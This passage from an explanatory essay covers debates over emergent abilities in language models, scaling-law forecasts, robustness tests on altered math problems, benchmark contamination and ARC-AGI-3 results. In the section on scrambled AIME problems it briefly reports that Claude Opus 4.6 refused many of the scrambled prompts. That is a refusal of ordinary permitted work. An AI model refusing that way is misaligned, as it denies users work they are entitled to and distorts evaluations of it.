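It is also unclear at what size the ability "appears". Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, but the survey's figure for addition at that size is only 8%. They also warn that the threshold for an ability isn't fixed, because better data or training can lower it.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

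Wei and colleagues had noticed that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement. A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) turned this suspicion into a calculation, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

Their starting point is that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. Suppose the average loss of a model with $N$ parameters follows a power law,

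$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0.$$

The probability of getting a token right is then roughly

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)},$$

which rises smoothly toward 1. Now suppose a test awards a point only if all $L$ tokens of the answer are right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others,

$$\text{exact match} \approx p(N)^L .$$

With an answer of 10 tokens, the two ways of scoring give very different pictures of the same progress:

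| Chance that each token is right | All 10 tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

For a 10-token answer, raising per-token accuracy $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 barely changes the exact-match score, but a slightly smaller increase from 0.8 to 0.99 raises the score from 11% to 90%. The expected number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, where $L$ is the answer length, falls steadily throughout.

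The same calculation makes the jump in three-digit addition look much less sudden. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Per-digit accuracy rose about 20 points in the first doubling and then about 13 points per doubling, so by this measure progress slowed slightly. This is only a rough check, because some sums have four digits and a model's mistakes aren't independent.

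Small test sets strengthen the illusion that abilities appear suddenly. If a model gets 0.1% of answers right on average, it has about a 90% chance ($0.999^{100}$) of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A tester would need around 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. On a graph, this model looks unable to do the task, and the next larger model looks as if it has acquired a new ability.

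Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They rescored the same answers, replacing exact match with token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. The jump became a smooth rise. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. But the second-largest model has 6.7 billion parameters and the largest has 175 billion, so both the jump and the smooth curve include a 26-fold gap in model size with no data.

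They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One is exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and no marks otherwise. This supports their explanation, but how strongly depends on how often testers use those two rules. If most tasks used them, most emergent abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.

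A more convincing demonstration came from image models, where nobody had reported sudden abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct pictures, and average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. They then deliberately made the ability seem to appear suddenly by counting the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cutoff instead.

Selection is also a problem. BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure is roughly a million). Among that many curves, a few will jump by chance.

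Schaeffer and colleagues say that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer put it more strongly in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The choice of metric may explain the jumps that are mirages, but the paper doesn't establish that all jumps are.

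### Objections to the mirage argument

People often care about exact success. If nine of the ten digits in an account number are right, the money still goes to the wrong place. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters in many practical and policy settings is all-or-nothing. A smoother score can also mislead. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on word unscrambling, edit distance improved steadily and then flattened out, while exact match jumped. The two were poorly correlated, so a falling edit distance didn't reliably mean a model was getting closer to solving the puzzles.

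But this objection only shows that a jump can matter, not that it was unpredictable. Wei and colleagues' definition combines the two, although a jump can matter and still be predictable. If you know that $p$ rises smoothly and that the answer has 10 tokens, you can calculate roughly when exact-match accuracy will rise sharply.

The calculation is sensitive, though, to errors in $p$ and to the assumption that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. A small error in $p$ becomes a relative error about $L$ times as large in the exact-match score. For a 100-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the score from 13% to 37%. With 10 tokens and $p=0.9$, independent mistakes give a score of 35%. If all the mistakes fell in the same tenth of the answers, the score would be 90%, and if every answer contained exactly one mistake, it would be zero.

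A different objection is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Size is a poor basis for comparison because training matters so much. LLaMA-13B, for example, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more and better-filtered text. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well regardless of size.

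On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems, models stayed at chance until loss reached about 2.2 and then improved gradually. The shared threshold is striking because the tests are so different. The value 2.2 is specific to this training text and way of splitting text into tokens, so readers should not expect the same value in other models.

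Du and colleagues repeated the two multiple-choice exams with continuous scores. The curve for the probability that the model gave to the correct option bent at the same place. So did the curve for the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities, although this score had also been improving before the bend. That earlier improvement doesn't necessarily mean the model was learning, because a model can improve its Brier score by spreading its guesses more evenly, without knowing any more about the answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

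Schaeffer and colleagues found that abilities of Google's LaMDA models that jumped under multiple-choice grading improved smoothly under the Brier score. Some of that smooth improvement could come from models becoming less overconfident, in which case their knowledge may still have jumped. Snell and colleagues also still saw emergence on MMLU and a commonsense test when they scored the probability of the right answer. The argument that emergence is a mirage works best for long answers graded by exact match, such as sums, and less well for multiple-choice exams.

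### Luck in training

Nearly all of these graphs show one training run per model size, because large runs are expensive. Each run starts from random weights and processes its data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when researchers train the same model hundreds of times with different seeds.

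They trained small models from 200 seeds per size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had mostly learned to handle longer numbers and one that hadn't, with few in between. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome flipped abruptly from failure to success. If a fraction $q$ of runs succeed with average accuracy $s$, and the rest have average accuracy $f$, the overall average is

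$$\bar{a} = q\,s + (1-q)\,f .$$

This average can rise smoothly with $q$ even though hardly any single model has average accuracy.

Variation between training runs can make a gradual change look sudden on a scaling graph. Suppose 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, in which case they will probably report a jump. There is also a 16% chance of the opposite result, which would look as if scaling had destroyed the ability.

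Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so the split isn't an artifact of exact match. They did find one abrupt change with size, a minimum capacity below which no run succeeded and just above which some runs succeeded very well. But this happened at much smaller sizes than the one where most runs succeed, which is where the threshold would probably appear on a single-run graph.

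Training large models from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so researchers approximated this for MMLU. They took a model with 500 million parameters, randomized its final layers, and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above, and the split also appeared in the loss. A model three times the size consistently scored about 25% or higher on the same mixture.

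Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, so the runs near zero had failed to learn to answer with a valid option. Much of this "breakthrough" therefore came from learning the exam's format, and only some of the better runs recovered knowledge of its subjects. The flat stretch in other MMLU graphs may partly have the same cause.

Zhao and colleagues found that a run either learns some skills or doesn't, even under continuous scoring, which is evidence against the mirage view. They also found that a skill doesn't appear at a fixed model size, which weakens the 2022 view. It is unknown whether today's largest models behave this way, because only their developers could see repeated runs, and there may not be any. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that several continuous measures of a model's output change abruptly at the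 same moment, revealing an internal reorganization. That result also comes from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict emergent abilities in the hardest case, when every available model still scores at chance. They used finetuning, which means further training on examples of the task itself. Finetuned models start to score above chance at a higher loss, that is, when they are weaker overall. With more finetuning data, still weaker models score above chance.

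They model a task score as flat until the loss $\ell$ falls to a point $E$ and rising in a straight line afterwards:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E-\ell,\,0) + B .$$

With $D$ finetuning examples, the point $E$ follows

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C .$$

Snell and colleagues fit the curve's constants by finetuning many saved copies of a small model on different amounts of data. They then extrapolate the curve down to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, to predict the loss at which a model will be able to do the task without finetuning.

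They fitted the curve on models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion that had passed the threshold. On all four benchmarks they tried, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true point, often much closer. An error of 0.1 nats can still correspond to a large difference in scale. By their own conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, 0.15 nats separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion.

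Researchers in one study could predict emergence using models trained with 4.3 times less compute for MMLU and 3.9 times less for math word problems, but only 1.9 times less for a commonsense test and 2.3 times less for a grammar test. If training compute grows about fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, that gives roughly 11 months of warning for MMLU and 5 months for the commonsense test. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's coding results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but those models could already solve some of the problems, and it is far easier to extrapolate from a low score than from zero.

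Snell and colleagues also used their method to forecast performance on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which all three LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero. They predicted that a model trained the same way would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has tested this forecast, which would have required Meta to train a model of that size on the same data.

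Even without a threshold, small models can be poor guides to larger ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and asked how many followed the simple curve that forecasters hope for,

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where $y$ is the task score and $x$ measures how badly the model predicts a reference text. Only 18 did, or 39%. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 61% jumped. Some got worse with scale, some went up and down, and others were noisy or showed no trend, with sudden breakthroughs only one category among several.

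Small changes in set-up also affected the results. On a commonsense test, one research group's models followed a clean curve while another's rose and fell, even though the groups used several of the same training texts. Changing the reference text could reverse which training data looked better. Some tasks seemed trendless only because they were badly sampled. One study found no trend on a reading test because its models were too similar, while another study with a wider range of models did find one. Lourie and colleagues relied on models from two existing projects, and they think better methods may make prediction more reliable.

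*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that careful choice of metric reduces irregular scaling but doesn't eliminate it, and that loss tracks capability well as long as the pre-training data stay the same. That condition, though easy to meet in an experiment, is hard to meet when forecasting rival companies' future models. Still, the relationship can hold across model families. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study of 31 models in which text compression, measured by prediction error, correlated at about −0.95 with scores on 12 benchmarks, so models with lower error tended to score higher.

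*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue the curve instead of choosing a formula. Its forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it hadn't seen. This is a real improvement, but average error is a poor measure of how well a method predicts jumps. If accuracy on a task stays flat and then jumps, a forecast of "no change" will be nearly right at every step except the jump.

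The most precise predictions concern single training runs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed and tried to predict when each would learn induction, the skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A component that attends to the previous token forms first, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

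Howe then tried to make the method fail by using an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token is useful even without induction. The early sign appeared in all 10 models that he had prevented from learning induction, a false alarm each time. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The study is a single-author preprint about small models and a skill whose internal mechanism researchers already understand. Nobody has identified the comparable parts for software engineering or medical diagnosis.

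### What "emergent" supports in a forecast

The label "emergent" supports wide uncertainty about a specific ability when the only evidence is a series of scores at chance. Many readers went further and took the 2022 paper as evidence that nobody can forecast what larger models will do. That conclusion was too strong even for the tasks in the paper, since some of the jumps disappear with a finer measure or a larger test set.

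A model's failure at one scale also doesn't show that larger models of the same design will fail. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause and proposed a different design. Google later scaled PaLM, a model of the same basic design as GPT-3, to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance.

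But Word in Context can't support the reverse claim, that larger models will succeed at every task current models fail. Wei and colleagues call such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence", and they count dozens in BIG-Bench on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models remained at chance. A list of emergent abilities includes only tasks on which models have already improved sharply. To estimate the odds for a task still at chance, a forecaster would need to know how many such tasks stayed there through the next tenfold increase in compute.

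The label is also a poor basis for predicting when abilities will appear. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that varied model size, data and compute in pre-training, on models trained between 2020 and 2023. Developers now get large gains from later stages too, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift scores substantially with no change in pre-training compute. A forecast based on a compute threshold may therefore give too late a date, or too early a one if the new models' training data contain less of what the task needs.

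Individual abilities can appear suddenly while overall progress stays steady. If a thousand abilities each appear abruptly but at different scales, their average rises smoothly. A forecaster can predict the average correctly without knowing which ability will appear next, so a smooth capability index offers little reassurance to a bank worried about one particular kind of attack.

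## Tests of generalization with altered, fresh and unfamiliar problems

A claim that a model "generalizes" is incomplete without a description of what the model learned from and what it then succeeded at. The *60 Minutes* report on PaLM and Bengali was wrong about what PaLM had learned from.

Suppose a model has learned from thousands of word problems about shopping. A tester could give it a newly written shopping problem, an existing one with the numbers changed, one that takes a hundred steps instead of five, or a game that comes with no instructions. The model can do well on the new shopping problem and very badly at the game. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with generalization, such as reaching a length limit before it finishes its answer.

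### Fresh problems of the same kind

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems whose 1,319 test questions have been online since 2021. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of them right. To check whether models had simply seen the answers, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and those most likely to reproduce GSM8K questions tended to drop further, a sign that memorization had inflated some scores. The strongest models hardly dropped, so memorization couldn't explain their high scores.

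### Altered problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, a widely cited paper from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could change while the solution steps stayed the same. They generated 50 versions of each template, for a total of 5,000 questions. They also made harder versions by adding clauses that affect the answer, and a version called GSM-NoOp by adding an irrelevant clause. In one GSM-NoOp question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total.

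These are the accuracies, in percent, for four of the 25 models:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that current language models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the steps they saw in training. The results on problems with new names and numbers are weak support for this, since GPT-4o's score fell by a tenth of a point. Other researchers objected that the paper used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

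The irrelevant clause lowered scores much more, and a fall from 95% to 63% is too large to be explained by the choice of statistical test. But some of these clauses might confuse people too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each, and o1-preview left the donated items out of its calculation. Students learn that every detail in a school problem is there for a reason, so some would probably make the same mistake. The researchers didn't give the questions to any students, so nobody knows how many would.

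Later models do better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) expanded the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests and ran them on four models. GPT-4o mini still broke down on problems with irrelevant or padded context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model from 2025, handled them cleanly. All four broke down when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. They also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, tending to calculate an answer instead of pointing out the problem. None of the four was a frontier model in 2026, so the results don't show whether the best systems share these weaknesses.

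Rewording barely affects the strongest models. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote 130 high-school problems four times each, changing the story and the variable names but not the numbers. The accuracy of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 75.4% to 63.8%. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, a difference of about four questions in 520, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained a fraction of a percentage point.

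Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They took problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, and scrambled the text in 13 reversible ways, such as reversing every word, weaving two problems together or writing the question in a zigzag. Every prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely maintained their accuracy, but accuracy fell by up to 54% on average for the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some of that fall may be due to the test's limit of 32,000 tokens, because unscrambling uses up tokens and any answer that reached the limit was marked wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, which lowered its score but doesn't show that it couldn't have solved the problems.

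Frontier models still do worse on some altered problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists accuracy drops on olympiad problems with changes such as new variable names, harmless typos and distracting information. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

### Longer problems and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 another Apple team, with several of the same members, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes

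$$2^n - 1$$

moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the short versions, then collapsed to zero as the puzzles grew. Near the collapse they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help.

Alex Lawsen published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days and listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said it had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but it made two serious objections. First, the models had to write out every move, and long solutions exceed their output limits. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, models could write it. Second, the Apple team had marked models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, since six or more pairs can't get across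 under the rules in a boat that holds three.

The objection about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about output limits is only partly right. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, a fifteen-disk solution needs over 300,000 tokens, far more than the 64,000 the Apple team allowed. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,500, and models were already failing at around that size. In a follow-up study, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, models could solve the puzzle in stages and still had trouble at about eight disks. However, they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

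Accuracy can also collapse without a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, with probability $p^{1023}$. This is 36% if $p$ is 0.999 and under 1% if $p$ is 0.995. The same arithmetic makes smooth progress look like a jump on exact-match tests. The collapse supports the modest conclusion that these models couldn't carry out a very long procedure by hand without making a mistake. Most people couldn't either, and they would also prefer to write a program.

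In the Apple paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed a river crossing that takes 11. Solution length can't explain this difference. The Apple team suggested that the model had rarely seen river crossings of that size in training, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is common in programming textbooks.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

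People sometimes claim that a model that predicts its data well has also learned the laws behind the data. Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model on the positions of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately.

Newton explained such orbits with a single law. The force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

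$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. If the model had learned something equivalent, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict the forces as well. The researchers gave it that training, and its predicted forces were poor. They then had an algorithm search for the formula that best fitted those predictions. It came back with nonsense, and with different nonsense for different samples of solar systems. The model behaved as if it had learned a collection of shortcuts that work for orbits.

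The model predicted orbits accurately without understanding physics, which someone who saw only its predictions could have missed. Nothing in its training required it to represent force. Kepler predicted planetary motion from ellipses decades before Newton explained it, and a model can continue an ellipse in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. It doesn't show that prediction never leads a model to such a law, and a small model trained only on orbits is a poor stand-in for a system trained on most of the internet.

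### Exact and soft contamination

All these tests rely on the tester knowing roughly what the model saw in training. Developers try to filter out exact contamination, where the training data contain a test item word for word, by searching for matching strings. This search won't catch a training item that poses the same problem in other words, which *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a semantic duplicate. A semantic duplicate is so close to the test item that learning to solve the duplicate is enough to solve the test item.

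To look for duplicates they needed a model with public training data, and chose Olmo 3. They converted 1% of its pre-training text and all of its post-training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

For each test item, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of training items and used a language model to check whether each was a duplicate. They then used a stronger model to recheck the flagged candidates.

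They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. When they tried published filtering methods, no single method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. They also found that about half of the logic benchmark ZebraLogic was in the training data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

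The MBPP result is solid but not very surprising. One MBPP problem is to flatten a nested list, which a programmer ought to have learned and any large collection of Python code will include somewhere. The CodeForces figure is less reliable because it counts problems with at least one duplicate among 100 or more candidates. If the judges wrongly accepted just 1% of unrelated pairs, 63% of problems would get at least one false duplicate. But the search covered only a small sample of the pre-training data, so it must also have missed real duplicates.

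To measure how much duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the held-out half. Accuracy on a related test of detective stories stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalization, meaning the gain extends to new items from the same benchmark but not to other benchmarks of the same ability.

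Fresh questions can reveal that a model memorized the old answers, but a model that generalizes shallowly, by learning the benchmark's style, will do well on the new questions too.

Results on the other benchmarks were more mixed. Rewritten versions of the ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped Olmo 3, and the most heavily altered ones made it worse. Duplicates of MBPP also raised its score on a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the gain extended beyond MBPP. The flat score on the detective stories is weak evidence because the model was close to guessing on that test from the start.

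These experiments used concentrated doses of duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more natural dose. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, and mixed duplicates of MuSR problems into ordinary training data at that rate. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the held-back problems than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, though, about half of the difference came from the model without duplicates getting worse during training. MuSR has no natural duplicates in Olmo's data, so the experiment estimates the possible effect of contamination rather than its effect on any published MuSR score.

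Spiesberger and colleagues describe the gains on benchmarks as real but partly shallow, and they warn readers against treating their paper as a debunking. They also concede, as an objection to their own project, that a model that generalizes only shallowly may be useful for every common task if developers train it on something close to each one. Most users would benefit from that, but a forecaster would still be wrong to expect the model to handle work nobody trained it for.

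### The ARC-AGI series

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a benchmark around this problem in 2019. He argued that with enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task, so skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills instead. In his puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, which requires only basic ideas like counting and symmetry.

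Language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, with GPT-3 at 0% and GPT-4o at about 5%. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, which had trained on much of the public practice set, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, partly because brute-force search could solve many of the original puzzles. It kept the format but combined rules in more complicated ways, and reasoning models at the time scored in the low single digits. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

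The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, describes these two versions in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", because the puzzle presents all the information at once. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people solved all 135 games, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

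People and models weren't being compared on the same scale, however. At launch, the score for a level was

$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the model took and $h$ the number taken by the second-best of ten human players. A model that needs ten times as many actions as this player gets 1%, not 10%. "Humans solve 100%" means only that somebody solved every game. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs of the public games that the average human tester would score 48%.

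Commentators often missed that the score also depends on how many actions a model takes. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto wrote in a newsletter article, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that the model solved fewer than one in ten games and that humans reliably score over 90%. But a model that finished every level would also score about 7.7% if it took 3.6 times as many actions as the human. He was right to stress how fast scores were rising, since GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% only three months earlier. He wrote that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year.

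Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize credited this to stronger reasoning, but The Decoder pointed out that Opus 5 was the first of these models whose developers could have prepared for the new format. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

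### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores to the official harness. OpenAI said the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

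In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that testers should not use a harness built for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report them clearly. This distinction is sound because a harness can supply a strategy for the game, while a setting that preserves a model's own reasoning does not. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the strategy had come from the builders.

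When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the foundation tested it both ways on games it doesn't publish. Its Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and compresses long histories, much as OpenAI had recommended. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort:

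| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 62.7% is the score to use for comparing models, because other companies' models were tested through the same interface. It is double Opus 5's score and eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The score also supports the claim that Astra can work out unpublished games of this kind using only its own notes.

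The 99.9% score supports the claim that someone who uses the Astra product with OpenAI's own memory settings can expect it to solve nearly every game like these. Together the two scores also suggest that most of Astra's losses on the Standard harness came from losing track of its earlier thinking, since it could evidently work out the rules when it kept that thinking. The comparison that spread fastest, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, doesn't show how much the new model improved, because the gain came partly from the harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had printed this comparison without the caveat.

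OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. With the Provider Adapter that is accurate, as every setting scores between 96.7% and 99.9% and the benchmark can hardly separate them. On the Standard harness it isn't, because scores there run from 17.5% to 62.7%. (Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, an oddity that ARC Prize leaves unexplained.)

### "AGI has arrived"

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went much further and declared that "AGI has arrived". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, but people often mean different things by it. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

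The foundation that made the test praised Astra but refused to call it AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra "the best model we've ever tested" in OpenAI's launch announcement, and the foundation described a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do in its own analysis. But when it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had said that a saturated benchmark wouldn't prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra still falls short.

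The scores are even less informative about OpenAI's definition, because ARC-AGI-3 tests performance on puzzle games rather than on work. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. A GDPval score would have been more relevant, though it wouldn't have settled the matter either. Huang may have had other evidence in mind, and he may turn out to be right under some definition, but ARC-AGI-3 can't establish that he is right under either of these two.

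The games still mattered, because results on them showed that language models can learn unfamiliar rules by exploring. In March 2026 every frontier model scored below 1% on games that untrained people had solved. A skeptic might have concluded then that language models lacked this ability, but that conclusion was untenable within six months. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

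## What benchmark scores measure

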